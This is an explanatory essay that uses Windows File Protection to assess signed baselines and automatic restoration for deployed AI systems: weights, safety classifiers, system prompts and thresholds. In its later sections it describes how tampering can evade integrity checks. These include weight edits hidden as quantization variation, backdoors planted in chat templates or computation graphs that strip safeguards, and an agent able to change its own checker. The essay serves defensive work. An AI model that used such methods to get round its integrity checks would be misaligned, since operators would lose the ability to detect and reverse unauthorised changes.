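# Signed baselines and automatic restoration for deployed AI systems: what carries over from Windows File Protection

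## How Windows File Protection worked

Windows File Protection was a feature of Microsoft's Windows 2000 and Windows XP. When a program replaced one of the operating system's own files, the feature detected the change and put the original back, usually without asking anyone. It recognised originals using signed lists of file fingerprints and took replacements from a store of known good copies on the computer's disk. It combined automatic restoration with a baseline, the approved state of a file or system against which a checker compares later states.

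Deployed AI systems also depend on approved files and settings: the model, the filters around it, and its standing instructions. Someone other than the approver might change these, by accident or on purpose. Whether a signed baseline and automatic restoration could protect them too depends mostly on the assumptions behind Windows File Protection. Those assumptions are easiest to see in the original setting, where careless installers caused the trouble.

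### Installers that overwrote shared files

Much of Windows consists of dynamic-link libraries (DLLs), files of code and data that several programs can use at once. Microsoft's *What is a DLL?* gives the example of Comdlg32, a library for common dialog boxes. An accounting program and a word processor can both use it instead of each including their own code for such a box. Sharing saves memory and disk space, and a fix to the library reaches every program that uses it. But those programs also depend on the shared file, so an installer that upgrades it, deletes it or replaces it with an earlier version may stop another program from running.

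This happened often enough to earn the nickname "DLL Hell". Raymond Chen's *Getting Out of DLL Hell* describes the usual case, in which somebody installs one program and a second, apparently unrelated program breaks because the two share a file but expect different versions of it. The damage could spread further when the shared file belonged to the operating system. Microsoft's reference page *Windows File Protection* lists unpredictable performance, erratic programs and failure of the operating system itself as possible effects.

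In the days of 16-bit Windows, software makers could ship copies of many system components with their own products. Microsoft's rule was that an installer that found a component already on the machine should compare version numbers and overwrite the existing file only with a newer one. This was safe as long as newer versions still worked with older programs, which Microsoft tried to ensure. But many installers overwrote existing files without checking. Microsoft's *Windows 95 defenses against installers that overwrite a file with an older version* (2026) recounts that on Windows 95 they replaced the current components with ones from Windows 3.1.

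Windows 95 had a forerunner of Windows File Protection. It kept backup copies of commonly overwritten files in a hidden folder, and after an installer finished, it compared the files in use with the backups. If a new file had a lower version number than the backup, Windows replaced it with the backup. If it had a higher number, Windows copied it into the backup folder as the new baseline, no matter who had made it.

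The scheme also had to detect when an installer had run, and Microsoft's programmers made Windows guess from the program's name and path. According to Raymond Chen's *How did Windows 95 decide that a setup program ran?* (Raymond, 2026), a program counted as an installer if its name contained "setup", "install", "inst" or one of three words that appear to be Italian, Turkish and Hungarian, or if its path contained "Setup". A reader pointed out that this rule would also match instant.exe. When a program matched, Windows postponed the check until the next start, because some installers shut Windows down, replaced the files from MS-DOS and restarted Windows.

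Microsoft tried to block changes to system files in the first place by using access control lists (ACLs), which determine which accounts may change a file. According to Microsoft's *Why doesn't Windows File Protection use ACLs to protect files?*, this didn't work because setup programs were written to overwrite system files. When Windows refused the write, they halted and reported that they could not install. Silently discarding the write also failed, because some programs reopened the file afterwards and compared it with the master copy on the installation CD. The Windows 95 team had run into the same behaviour. According to Microsoft, they also found that some installers asked the user what to do, and a few rebooted the machine to overwrite the file from a batch script.

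The approach that worked was to let the installer finish, then repair any system files it had changed. Windows File Protection kept this approach, so it detected and repaired changes but did not prevent them. By the time its successor in Windows Vista began blocking these writes, installer authors had learned to leave system files alone.

### Hashes, signatures and catalogues

To repair a file, a system has to know which version is correct. Windows 2000 replaced the version-number rule for deciding this with cryptography. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file's bytes, and it changes if any byte changes. A digital signature is a value made with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can use the signature to confirm who approved some bytes and that nobody has altered them since. A catalogue is a signed list of the hashes of approved files, so one signature can cover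 many files.

Microsoft's *Using MakeCat* describes how to build and use a catalogue of file hashes. The MakeCat tool reads a list of files, hashes each one and stores each hash separately in the catalogue. The publisher then signs the catalogue and sends it out. The recipient hashes the files again and compares the results with the stored hashes.

The comparison is exact. A catalogue shows whether a file has changed but not what the change does, so even a well-meant correction fails the check. In its guidance for driver developers, Microsoft warns that correcting a misspelling in a driver package, even by one byte, invalidates the package's signature, and that the developer must then get a new one.

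The signature also protects the list itself. Windows Server 2008, a later system that still used catalogues, treated every hash in a system catalogue as invalid if the catalogue's signature was damaged, according to Microsoft's *Catalog File Validation*. Windows also checks that it trusts both the signer and the certification authority, the organisation that vouches for the signer's identity, as Microsoft's *Digital Signatures* explains. These checks have to end at a root of trust, a component that everyone assumes is correct because nothing beneath it checks it.

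On a Windows 2000 machine, part of that root was a store of trusted certificates, and an administrator could delete from it. One certificate, for VeriSign's time-stamping service, was named "No Liability Accepted". Microsoft's *Windows File Protection may not start* describes what could happen if it was deleted. Windows displayed a warning that unrecognised versions had replaced important files, and asked for the installation CD. When the user inserted the CD, the message box closed, but the system log might record that the feature had failed to initialise. The fix was to copy the missing certificate from another computer.

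The main catalogue was in a folder named catroot, inside the system directory. Windows 2000's backup program treated the catalogue and the system files as one unit. Administrators could restore individual operating system files on Windows NT 4.0, but the Windows 2000 program did not allow this. Microsoft's *Boot and System Files* gives no reason for the change, but a plausible one is that a catalogue and files backed up in different months would not match.

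### One replaced file, step by step

Suppose an accounting package's installer replaces comdlg32.dll in the Windows system folder with its own older version. The write succeeds, and the installer continues.

Windows File Protection detects the write through a directory change notification, a general Windows service. Microsoft's *Obtaining Directory Change Notifications* describes how a program names a directory and waits until something in it changes, such as a file's name, size or last write time. The notification arrives whether or not an installer wrote the file. But it arrives only after the change, so for some interval, probably a short one, the wrong file is in place and another program could load it.

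The feature then works out which file changed and whether that file is on its list. According to Microsoft's *Protected Resource List*, the list covers files that Windows itself installed with the extensions .dll, .exe, .ocx and .sys, along with three font files. (Other Microsoft pages differ slightly; one for Windows 2000 describes "most" system files on the CD as protected, and another describes all of them that way.) Installers could retrieve the full list through a Windows function. The feature ignores a library that the accounting package installs for its own use, because that file is not on the list. Comdlg32.dll came with Windows and is on the list, so the process continues.

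The feature then looks up the file's signature in the catalogue to determine whether the new file is the correct version. If it is, nothing more happens, which is how an official update gets through. Microsoft's *Troubleshooting Tools and Strategies*, part of the Windows 2000 documentation, describes the test more loosely, saying that the file passes if it is the correct Microsoft version or has a digital signature. Either way, the old comdlg32.dll from the accounting package should fail, as long as no catalogue on the machine lists its signature.

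Now the feature needs a good copy, and it searches three places in a fixed order, which Microsoft's *Detecting Resource Replacement* gives as follows:

1. the cache, a folder named dllcache that holds known good copies on the local disk;
2. the network install path, if the administrator installed Windows over a network;
3. the Windows CD, if the installation came from a CD.

If the feature finds the file in the cache, or can locate the installation source by itself, it copies the approved version over the unapproved one. By then, the accounting package's installer has already reported success. Microsoft's main support article on the feature describes the replacement as silent. The feature logs it in the System log as event 64001, which names the file, records the attempt to replace it, and gives preserving "system stability" as the reason for restoring it.

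How silently Windows replaced the file seems to have depended on the version or the settings. According to the Windows 2000 documentation, the feature showed an administrator a message by default, with advice to contact the application's vendor if the application then misbehaved. This advice implies that a program had written the file for a reason and might not work without it, and that the vendor was responsible for fixing the problem.

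When the automatic search fails, a dialog box prompts for the CD or reports that the network location is unavailable. Only an administrator can see the box, so if none is logged on, it appears once one logs on. If the administrator cancels, the wrong file stays and the log records the cancellation.

Restoring files from a network share could fail because Windows File Protection ran under the computer's local system account, which might not have permission to read the share. Microsoft's *The Windows File Checker Utility Cannot Restore Protected Operating System Files* reports that restoration did not work at all if the installation files were on a Novell NetWare server, a common kind of office file server at the time. The user typed in a name and password and got the same prompt again.

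### The size of the cache

Microsoft's support article gives a total of about 2,700 protected system files and a default cache size of 400 MB, which is about 150 KB per file. Microsoft gives different defaults elsewhere, unlimited in the *Protected Resource List* and 50 MB in an article on the file-scanning tool in Windows XP.

Separating the editions resolves most of the disagreement. Microsoft's *Limit Windows File Protection cache size* gives a default of 50 MB for Windows 2000 Professional, the desktop edition, and no limit for Windows 2000 Server. Microsoft's *System File Checker* describes a matching policy, in which servers cached all system files for reliability and desktops cached only the most critical ones. The support article gives the 400 MB figure for a registry value of 0xFFFFFFFF, which is 4,294,967,295 in decimal. According to the page on cache limits, administrators should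 enter that same number for "unlimited". So 400 MB was probably the space a complete cache took up rather than a limit.

The cache had a size limit to save disk space. Windows 2000 stopped adding files to it when less than 600 MB of the disk remained free, and Windows XP stopped with somewhat more space left. Windows File Protection restored drivers from the compressed archive that came with Windows instead of the cache.

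At the end of Windows setup, Windows File Protection scanned all protected files and copied only verified versions into its cache. It scanned them first because an unattended installation could include other companies' programs, which might already have overwritten protected files. Later, if a protected file changed and the cache had no copy of it, the feature checked the version then in use and cached a copy if it was correct.

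An administrator could edit the Windows registry, the database where Windows keeps its settings, to resize the cache or move it to another folder.

### Changes that Windows allowed

System files do have to change sometimes, if only because Microsoft finds faults in them. Microsoft supported four ways of replacing a protected file on Windows XP and Windows Server 2003:

- service packs, which are large collections of updates;
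- hotfixes, which repair single faults;
- upgrades of the whole operating system;
- Windows Update, the online service.

The *Windows File Protection* reference page also lists the device driver installer as a supported way to replace protected files. If a file was replaced any other way, the feature restored the original. All the supported routes carried files that Microsoft had signed, so the feature did not have to check whether a particular change made sense.

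Microsoft told application developers not to try to replace protected files on Windows 2000, and to build components that could exist in several versions side by side. Windows Installer, Microsoft's standard program for installing applications, called Windows File Protection to write protected files instead of writing them itself, and the feature supplied the copies from its cache.

That copy was not always the version the application needed. According to Microsoft's *Using Windows Installer and Windows Resource Protection*, Windows Installer compared versions once the file was in place and, if the application's package contained a newer one, told the user that the operating system might need an update first. The application then had to wait for Microsoft to supply the update. This was tolerable for an operating system with one publisher, but the same page describes some shared components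 that came from other companies after Windows was installed, so no fixed catalogue could list them in advance. The feature protected each of these components as it arrived, but to repair one it had to request the original package from Windows Installer, and that package might no longer be available.

### The System File Checker

Change notifications only help while a process is running to receive them. To find changes missed by notifications, Windows had the System File Checker (sfc.exe), a command-line tool that scanned all protected files and replaced the incorrect ones. Windows setup ran this scan at the end of installation. Administrators could later run it immediately, at the next startup or at every startup, but Windows did not scan at startup by default.

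Scanning at every start could leave a server unprotected. With certain settings, Windows File Protection waited for an administrator to log on at the machine's own console rather than remotely. According to Microsoft's support article, the computer had no protection during this wait, which could last indefinitely.

The tool also checked Windows File Protection's cache and catalogues. It refilled the cache, from the installation files if necessary. If a catalogue was missing or damaged, Windows File Protection renamed any damaged catalogue and fetched a copy from the cache, which also held the spare system files. If the cache had no copy, Windows File Protection prompted the user for the Windows CD.

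The catalogue determined which files were correct, and the cache held the copies used to repair both the files and the catalogue. This was an efficient defence against a disk error or a badly written installer, since neither was likely to damage the catalogue and the cache together. The installation CD was the only part that software on the machine could not rewrite, and Windows File Protection checked it last.

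### The parts of an AI system that correspond

Several components of a deployed AI system could play the role of the protected file. The weights are the numbers learned in training that determine how a model turns input into output, and, like a DLL, they are stored as files. A safety classifier is a separate model that screens inputs or outputs and can block them. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes a two-stage arrangement in which a probe that uses little compute reads the model's internal activations (the intermediate numbers it computes) on all traffic and passes any suspicious exchange to a stronger classifier. Such an arrangement also needs a threshold for what counts as suspicious and a rule for where the exchange goes next. The system prompt is the operator's standing instructions, written in ordinary text and placed before the user's messages. Hashemi Natanzi and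 Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, advise developers to treat prompts as configuration and not as a safe place for secrets. They define a language model system broadly, to include the models, prompts, safety policies, document retrieval, memory, connections to outside tools, monitoring and human operators. The narrower term "safety configuration" covers the weights, classifiers, prompts, thresholds and routing rules that determine how safely a deployed system behaves. AI developers can already produce a signed list of hashes, called a manifest, for at least those components that are files.

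### Seven conditions

How well Windows File Protection worked depended on certain conditions being true of Windows system files and of the people and programs that changed them. Microsoft did not set these conditions out as a list, but each follows from a step in the mechanism.

1. Each protected file has one exact correct form. The check compares hashes, so a file that differs from the approved one by a single byte counts as wrong.
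2. The catalogue covers everything that matters. Windows File Protection did nothing about a file that was not on its list, whatever that file did to the system.
3. The system detects a change before the change does harm. Notifications came after the write, and scans came only when somebody had scheduled them.
4. Legitimate changes come through a few known channels. The feature reversed everything else, including changes that the owner of the computer wanted.
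5. The approved version is good. A signature identifies who approved the bytes and shows that they are unaltered, and the feature had no other test of quality.
6. The cache, the catalogue and the checker are harder to alter than the live file. In Windows they normally shared a disk with the files they protected, and an administrator could change their settings.
7. Putting the old bytes back is the right response. The feature restored first and left a log entry for anyone who wanted to know why the file had changed.

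## Accidental overwriting and deliberate tampering

How strictly those conditions have to hold depends on what is changing the files. A failing disk does not go looking for the cache, but a person who wants a change to last might. There are three sources of change to separate:

- accident or corruption, where a disk fault, a careless program or a mistaken person alters a file and nobody is trying to get past the check;
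- an intruder without full control of the machine, who wants the change to stay but cannot alter the checker, the catalogue or the cache;
- someone acting deliberately with administrator rights, their own or stolen, who can alter all of these.

The accounting package's installer is a case of accidental overwriting, although it probably ran with administrator rights. Johansson explains in *New ACLs Improve Security in Windows Vista* that most people on Windows XP used an administrator account. Home users almost certainly did, because every account added during setup was an administrator. Any program they started had the same rights, so a typical installer could have switched off Windows File Protection, but its developers had no reason to make it do so.

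Microsoft designed the feature for programs like that. It gives "system stability" as the reason in both the log entry and the dialog boxes that ask for the CD, and its support article does not mention attackers or malicious software.

### Code Red II

In August 2001, less than two years after Windows 2000 came out, somebody with a reason to disable the feature released Code Red II, a worm that spread between web servers running Microsoft's software. According to the security company F-Secure, the worm installed a back door that let anyone with a web browser run commands on the infected machine. It also turned off the checking of system files. F-Secure calls the disabled feature the System File Checker, while an analysis on the website of the software company GRC calls it Windows File Protection and says it was completely disabled.

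Windows File Protection would probably not have removed the worm's own files even if it had stayed on, because the worm added new files that were not on the feature's list and left the protected ones alone. Turning the feature off probably mattered more afterward, because anyone who later used the back door could replace protected files without Windows restoring them.

The worm's author had programmed it to stop spreading on 1 October, but the back door stayed. Microsoft released a clean-up program, described in *Tool to Remove Obvious Effects of the Code Red II Worm*, that deleted the worm's files and restarted the machine to clear the worm from memory. The program could not undo anything other attackers had done in the meantime, so Microsoft recommended rebuilding any infected server that faced the internet, along with any other servers its infection had put at risk. Neither Microsoft's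 list of what the tool did nor F-Secure's removal instructions include turning file protection back on, so a server could have gone through the whole clean-up and still had no file protection.

Restoration therefore failed in two ways. The worm had enough rights to turn off file protection, and once it had done so, nobody could tell which files were still trustworthy, so restoring only those known to have changed was not enough.

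### Refusing the write

Windows Vista and Windows Server 2008 replaced Windows File Protection with Windows Resource Protection. Although Microsoft's *About Windows Resource Protection* calls this a new name for Windows File Protection, the new feature also covers folders and registry keys, and the list of protected file types grew from a handful to more than ninety.

Only the TrustedInstaller account has permission to change a protected resource. It belongs to a service, a program that Windows runs in the background. Administrators and the system account that many parts of Windows use can read and run the files but cannot write to them.

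If the accounting package's installer tries to overwrite comdlg32.dll on Vista, Windows checks the permissions and returns an "access denied" error. The approved file stays in place, so the system no longer has the older design's gap between overwriting and repair. Official updates still get through because TrustedInstaller installs them.

Some installers still halted when Windows refused a write, as they had in the 1990s. Microsoft's remedy was a compatibility layer that hid the refusal. Microsoft's *Resolve Issues with Windows Resource Protection using the WRPMitigation Shim* (2008) explains how it worked:

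1. The layer lets the installer attempt the operation.
2. If the attempt fails, the layer checks whether the file is a protected one.
3. If it is, the layer reports success anyway. For a deletion or a move, nothing else happens.
4. For a write, the layer creates a temporary file and directs the installer's data there.

The post describes a test of this with an application that tried to update kernel32.dll, a central Windows library. The data turned up in a file named WRP112.tmp. The layer did not help when an installer put its own copy of a library somewhere unusual. One installer had given a Windows 2000 library the file extension of an icon. Microsoft's *Supported Resource Replacement Mechanisms* says that Windows falsely reports success only to well-known installers of older programs, when an administrator runs them and the protection is the only reason for the refusal.

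Since fewer files would need repair, Windows could keep fewer spare copies. According to Microsoft, the new cache holds only the files needed to restart Windows, and nobody can change its size or its list of files.

The purpose was still mostly stability. Microsoft's *Application Compatibility* says the feature protects the system from the "inadvertent impact" of installers and of administrators' own changes. The feature also helped somewhat against an intruder without full control. In Johansson's example, an attacker who takes over a Windows service with limited rights on Vista cannot use it to replace system files, which makes it a bit harder to hide malicious software among them. But he calls the arrangement "a thin layer of protection", because an administrator can take ownership of a file and then grant themselves permission to delete it.

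### Microsoft's position on administrators

Microsoft does not regard this as a flaw. Raymond Chen, who has worked on Windows for more than thirty years, often writes about supposed vulnerabilities that an attacker can exploit only after becoming an administrator. He groups them under a line from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* about being on the wrong side of a door.

Microsoft's *It rather involved being on the other side of this airtight hatchway* (2024) describes someone who found that a corrupted value in one administrative setting would ruin Windows at the next start, and who asked for a reward. Chen replied that an administrator who wants to ruin Windows can just delete its files. The finder pointed out that Windows makes some settings read-only even to administrators. Chen compared these to the cover over an emergency switch, which prevents people from pulling the switch by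 accident but does not stop anyone who means to. He accepted that, for reliability, Windows could sensibly recognise the bad value and stop before doing permanent damage. Windows File Protection was also a reliability measure of this kind.

A few months later, Raymond Chen (2024), in *It rather involved being on the other side of the airtight hatchway*, discussed an even simpler report, in which someone had "bypassed" a security feature by turning it off. Chen answered, "Well yeah, because you disabled it." He made the argument again in Microsoft's *It rather involved being on the other side of this airtight hatchway* (2026), comparing the report to a complaint that a door lock is insecure because people inside can open it. Such reports are so common that he had written most of the second post before he noticed that it repeated the first.

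By this reasoning, Code Red II exposed a fault in the web server software that let the worm in, not in Windows File Protection.

Microsoft's official policy reflects the same view. Under its criteria for deciding which Windows vulnerabilities to fix, Microsoft normally issues a fix only if a flaw is severe enough and defeats either a security boundary, which separates code and data that have different levels of trust, or a security feature that Microsoft has promised to maintain. The criteria place administrators inside the trusted part of Windows and state that administrators can disable security features and uninstall security updates. Microsoft's *The immutable laws of security* also states that a computer is only as secure as its administrator is trustworthy.

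Some later systems do limit their administrators, as a reader named Markus Kuhn rightly objected under the first of Chen's posts. His example was Apple's System Integrity Protection. According to Apple's *About System Integrity Protection on your Mac*, the root user, the most powerful account on a Mac, once had no restrictions, and software gained root's powers whenever somebody typed an administrator's password to install it. System Integrity Protection stops even root from modifying protected parts of the system. According to Apple's developer documentation, the owner can turn it off only after starting the Mac in a separate recovery system. A program with root's powers in the ordinary system therefore cannot simply turn it off, as Code Red II did with Windows File Protection.

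Microsoft has moved the same way in places. Its criteria now include a Secure Kernel, which the computer's virtualisation hardware keeps apart from ordinary Windows and which is not covered by the rule that excuses attacks by administrators. In May 2026 Microsoft added a feature that should prevent an attacker with administrator rights from extracting certain cryptographic keys. It has been less sure about Windows 11's "administrator protection", which gives people administrator rights only for the length of one approved task. Microsoft's *Administrator protection* called it a new security boundary, but the company's *August 27, 2026—KB5120998 (OS Builds 26200.9278 and 26100.9278) Preview* (2026) says it is not a formal one. The general policy also has critics, including the SafeBreach researchers whose 2024 work on downgrading Windows components was reported in SC Media's *Windows Update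 takeover lets an attacker revive a patched flaw*.

Chen and Kuhn disagree less than they first appear to. In a footnote to the 2026 post, Chen compares the off switch to the one for the shields in a science-fiction film. If the hero reaches it, the flaw lies in whatever was supposed to guard it. Apple guarded its switch, while Windows 2000 let any administrator, and any program an administrator ran, reach it.

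### Who can change a deployed AI system

For an AI system, the first question is who the administrator is. If a company runs a model on its own servers, some of its staff have administrator rights and its customers have none. Someone who downloads the weights and runs them at home is the administrator.

Storage faults are the closest match to what Windows File Protection handled well. If a disk error flips a few bits in a weights file, the checker can detect the mismatch and fetch the approved copy. The fault might also damage the manifest or the spare copy, but it has no realistic chance of producing a valid signature for the damaged weights, so the checker would detect the damage and could try another copy. Restoration should work as long as the spare copies are not all on the same failing disk.

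Staff can also overwrite approved settings by mistake. Suppose an engineer copies an old settings file onto the live servers, and a threshold in it makes the safety classifier block much less than it should. If the baseline includes that threshold, the checker can restore the approved value within moments, and the engineer will probably welcome the correction.

How well restoration works against an outside intruder depends on what the intruder can access. If the intruder can write to the folder that holds the weights but cannot touch the checker, the manifest or the spare copies, the system will reverse the change. Restoration does not close the way in, though, so the intruder can make the change again or try something the baseline does not cover. An intruder who also gains administrator rights over the checker can disable it, as Code Red II did to Windows File Protection. The operator then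 needs to rebuild the system from copies the intruder could not reach, because restoring one file at a time could make the system look safe when it isn't.

Staff who make deliberate changes are harder to classify. An employee might be able to edit a live system prompt without approval, as in the unauthorised changes to the prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok in 2025. If the same employee can also sign a new baseline or stop the checker, restoration achieves nothing. But a company can divide these powers, so that one person edits the prompt, another signs the approved version, and the checker runs on a machine that neither of them administers. The employee is then in much the same position as an intruder without full control, and restoration can reverse the edit. Dividing powers this way was hardly possible on a home computer in 2001, where one account usually had all of them. It is much easier for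 a company with many servers and employees, although the company still has to trust whoever administers the checker.

No similar protection exists against the owner of a downloaded model, who can change the weights, delete the safety classifier, or run the model with software that has no checker. A developer who publishes weights therefore cannot rely on restoration to keep the model's safety training in place. An owner can still use a signature to check that the download arrived intact, but this only guards against accidents and other people's tampering, and the owner can stop checking at any time.

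An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks by using software tools. Restoration can reverse an agent's changes to its own settings only if the agent's permissions don't also let it change the checker, the baseline or the spare copies.

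## What a signature over an AI system covers

In all these cases, a checker can restore only what somebody has listed and signed. Two of the seven conditions concern that list. The first is that each protected file has one exact correct form, and the second is that the catalogue covers everything that matters. Existing software for signing AI models meets the first condition for a model's files about as well as a Windows catalogue did. The second is much harder to meet, because much of what determines a deployed model's behaviour is not in those files.

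### How model signing works

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group that works on the security of open-source software, released version 1.0 of its model-signing program in April 2025 and a specification for the signature format that June. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe the format. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from another industry group, the Coalition for Secure AI, has more on verification. The whole sequence runs as follows:

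1. The program hashes every file in the model's folder. These can include the weights, configuration files, datasets and the tokenizer, which converts text into the numbered pieces that a model reads. If a file is extremely large, the program can hash it in portions.
2. It lists each file's path and hash in a manifest.
3. The publisher signs the manifest as a whole. The program stores the manifest and signature together in a separate file, so nothing in the model itself changes.
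4. The recipient runs the program again to verify the model. It checks that the signature is valid and belongs to a signer the recipient trusts.
5. It hashes the files on disk and compares the results with the manifest. The model passes only if every hash matches.

CoSAI recommends verifying a model right after downloading it and ideally again just before loading it into memory. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) recommends checking the model each time anyone uses it.

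A Windows catalogue also put many file hashes under one signature. Windows File Protection checked each file separately, but model signing passes or fails the whole set. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) gives a reason for this. If a publisher signed each file separately, users could mix signed files that don't belong together. For example, an old tokenizer paired with new weights would pass every check.

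Windows also had one main publisher to trust, but models come from many, so the recipient has to specify whose signature to accept. The signing program's default method uses Sigstore, a public signing service. As Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains, the service ties a short-lived certificate to the signer's existing account and records the signature in a public log. A company can watch the log for models signed in its name without permission.

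The biggest difference is that model signing has no counterpart to the Windows cache. In its walkthrough, Red Hat signs a model, deletes its config.json file and verifies the model again. The program reports a signature mismatch but doesn't restore the file. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* describes an early version of an add-on for Kubernetes, a system that runs software across many servers. If verification fails, the add-on stops the program that needs the model from starting, but it doesn't fetch a good copy. It checks only programs that had a particular label when Kubernetes created them.

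Adding restoration would not be difficult. The manifest already contains the hash of each approved file, so a program could take a copy from anywhere and check it against the hash.

### Which models carry signatures

NVIDIA is the clearest case of adoption. It has signed every model it publishes in NGC, its online catalogue, since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. Signed models have a badge on their pages, and anyone can verify them with NVIDIA's public certificate and the OpenSSF program. One of NVIDIA's examples is Llama 3.1, which Meta trained. The signature shows that NVIDIA published those files, but not that they match Meta's own release.

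Elsewhere, signing looks more tentative. IBM's *Signature verification* explains how to check signatures on the company's Granite models, but calls signing an experimental feature that may change. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes an experiment with Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and datasets, in which the site automatically signed models at upload using the uploader's identity.

Counts of signed models for 2026 are hard to find, but *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) reports that publishers commonly sign only some of a model's files, such as the weights, and that signing a complete release is rare on open model-sharing sites.

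### Compressed copies

A published weights file meets the first condition as well as comdlg32.dll did. It has one correct sequence of bytes, and retraining the model produces a new file that needs a new signature. But many people who run models on their own machines use a quantized copy instead of the file the developer released. A quantized copy is compressed by storing each weight less precisely, often in about four bits instead of sixteen. This changes the bytes, so the original signature can't be used to verify the copy.

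*What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) studied compressed copies in GGUF, a file format used by the popular program llama.cpp. To make such a copy, llama.cpp divides the weights into small blocks and stores a scale and a set of short codes for each block. Each weight is roughly its code multiplied by the block's scale. The program searches for the scale that gives the smallest error. The person compressing the model can also supply calibration data, gathered by running the model over sample text, to make the search give some weights more importance than others.

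The result of that search can depend on the computer. To calculate a × b + c, some builds of the program round once at the end, while others round after both the multiplication and the addition. The difference is tiny, but when two scales are almost equally good, it can change which one the program selects and therefore the stored codes. Liu and Tsai compressed the same model on an Apple computer and a Linux computer, using the same release of llama.cpp with its default settings. The two files differed for three of the four compression types they tried.

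The researchers then examined what publishers disclose in the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site. They excluded two that contained no GGUF weights, leaving 198 from 61 publishers. For one file in each, they checked whether an outsider could get the original weights and any calibration data, and whether the publisher had recorded the version of the compression program and the environment that produced it, such as the compiler and processor type. None of the 198 met all these requirements.

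No file could have passed on its metadata alone, because GGUF has no field for the build environment. Liu and Tsai therefore also searched the model cards, where publishers describe their models. Nineteen cards listed the llama.cpp release, but none listed the compiler, processor type or rounding setting. By the more generous of their two counts, 148 of the 198 files had their original weights and calibration data available and lacked only a record of how the file was made.

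So the zero is a measure of disclosure, and many of the files may well be possible to rebuild. Liu and Tsai tested this on four repositories from a publisher who discloses more than most, with two target files in each. Using only the information on the cards, they reproduced one of the eight. They then supplied two missing settings:

- whether the program rounded once or twice;
- which compression type the publisher had used for each part of the model, where this differed from the standard recipe.

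The second setting was in the compressed file's header, but the card gave only an overall label. With these settings, they reproduced seven of the eight files bit for bit on an x86 processor, the kind in most PCs and servers, and five on an arm64 processor, the kind in Apple's recent computers. Two of the arm64 failures occurred because the processors stored blocks of zeros differently, which had no effect on the numbers. The eighth file came from an older release of llama.cpp and matched none of the six configurations they tried.

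Liu and Tsai regenerated one publisher's calibration data from the same text, and although the values were very close, none of the 186 entries matched the original exactly. Compressing the model with the regenerated data instead of the original changed 141 of its 335 weight arrays. A publisher who wants others to be able to check a compressed copy therefore has to supply the original calibration file and sign its hash.

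Ordinary software is well ahead of AI systems in reproducibility. Liu and Tsai note that rebuilding produces identical bytes for more than 96% of the packages in one release of Debian, a version of Linux.

A signature on a compressed copy of a model shows who published it, but not that they compressed the original honestly. Someone who altered the weights during compression could still validly sign the result. The person who compresses a model usually doesn't work for the company that trained it, so no signature connects the two files. To check that one came from the other, somebody has to compress the original again and compare hashes, which works only if honest compression always produces the same bytes.

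If it doesn't, a verifier has to tolerate some differences, which could hide tampering. For a model with 1.5 billion weights, Liu and Tsai estimate that about two million small, randomly placed changes could pass as ordinary variation between builds. They also made targeted changes that altered the model's next word on two of three test prompts without triggering any of their statistical tests. They recommend choosing one rounding method and comparing exact hashes. Fixing the rounding made all four compression types match across their two machines, with no measurable loss of quality. A proposal to make this the default in llama.cpp was still open in September 2026.

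*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a signed record that links the hashes of the original, the compressed copy and the compression program. This would at least give the person responsible a specific claim to vouch for, but it would still be their own claim. Liu and Tsai also point out that a hash identifies the compression program without describing how to build an equivalent one on a different kind of machine.

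None of this prevents restoration. An operator who signs a compressed copy can detect later changes to it and restore the signed bytes, so the first condition holds for that copy. But the baseline begins only when the operator accepts the copy, so restoration will preserve any earlier tampering.

### Other parts that shape behaviour

The second condition requires a list of everything that matters, and the weights are only one item on it. A model's behaviour also depends on at least these parts:

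- The tokenizer. If it splits text differently, the model receives different numbers for the same words. It is normally a file, so a publisher can easily include it.
- The chat template, which arranges the system prompt, the user's messages and the model's replies into the text that the model reads. Liu and Tsai cite two 2026 studies in which researchers planted hidden behaviour in the template and left the weights alone.
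- The computation graph, which specifies the operations that turn an input into an output and the order in which they happen. Schulz, Kawasaki and Ring (2025), in *ShadowLogic*, found that changes to the graph can remove a model's safeguards while leaving its weights intact, so a checksum of the weights misses them.
- Adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that an operator loads on top of a model to specialise it. The base model's file stays the same whichever adapter the operator uses.
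- Sampling settings, which govern how the software picks each next word from the probabilities that the model computes. Operators may keep defaults in a file, but an individual request can often override them.
- Inference code, the software that loads the weights and does the arithmetic, along with the compiler and drivers it depends on.

These parts can change without an attack. Schulz and colleagues cite a test in which a standard tool for optimising computation graphs changed the accuracy of nearly 30% of the classification networks.

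The OpenSSF format can cover any of these parts that exist as files. According to *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, the attack it studies would fail if the defender signed the whole release, including templates and metadata, and verified it when the model was in use. Gaps in coverage arise mostly because people leave files out of the signature. Users can also tell the verification program to skip files. IBM's command uses this option to ignore the folder and settings file created for Git, which is used to download the model. Skipping those files is sensible, but the same option could also leave a chat template unchecked.

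Model signing is stricter than Windows File Protection about added files. Windows File Protection ignored files that were not on its list, but IBM warns users to make sure that nobody has added files to the folder, which suggests that an extra file is enough to make verification fail.

Settings that exist only on a running server are harder to cover with a signature. The first version of Sharif's proposal includes a signed record of each deployment, with the model's name, the hash of its weights, a key for signing outputs and evidence about the hardware. The record has no field for the system prompt, sampling settings, classifier thresholds or routing.

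### Three faults that changed Claude's responses

In August and early September 2025, some users of Anthropic's Claude models noticed that the answers had got worse. Anthropic closed the incident on 17 September, according to its *Model output quality* (2025), after publishing a technical explanation. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* attributes the decline to three separate infrastructure faults.

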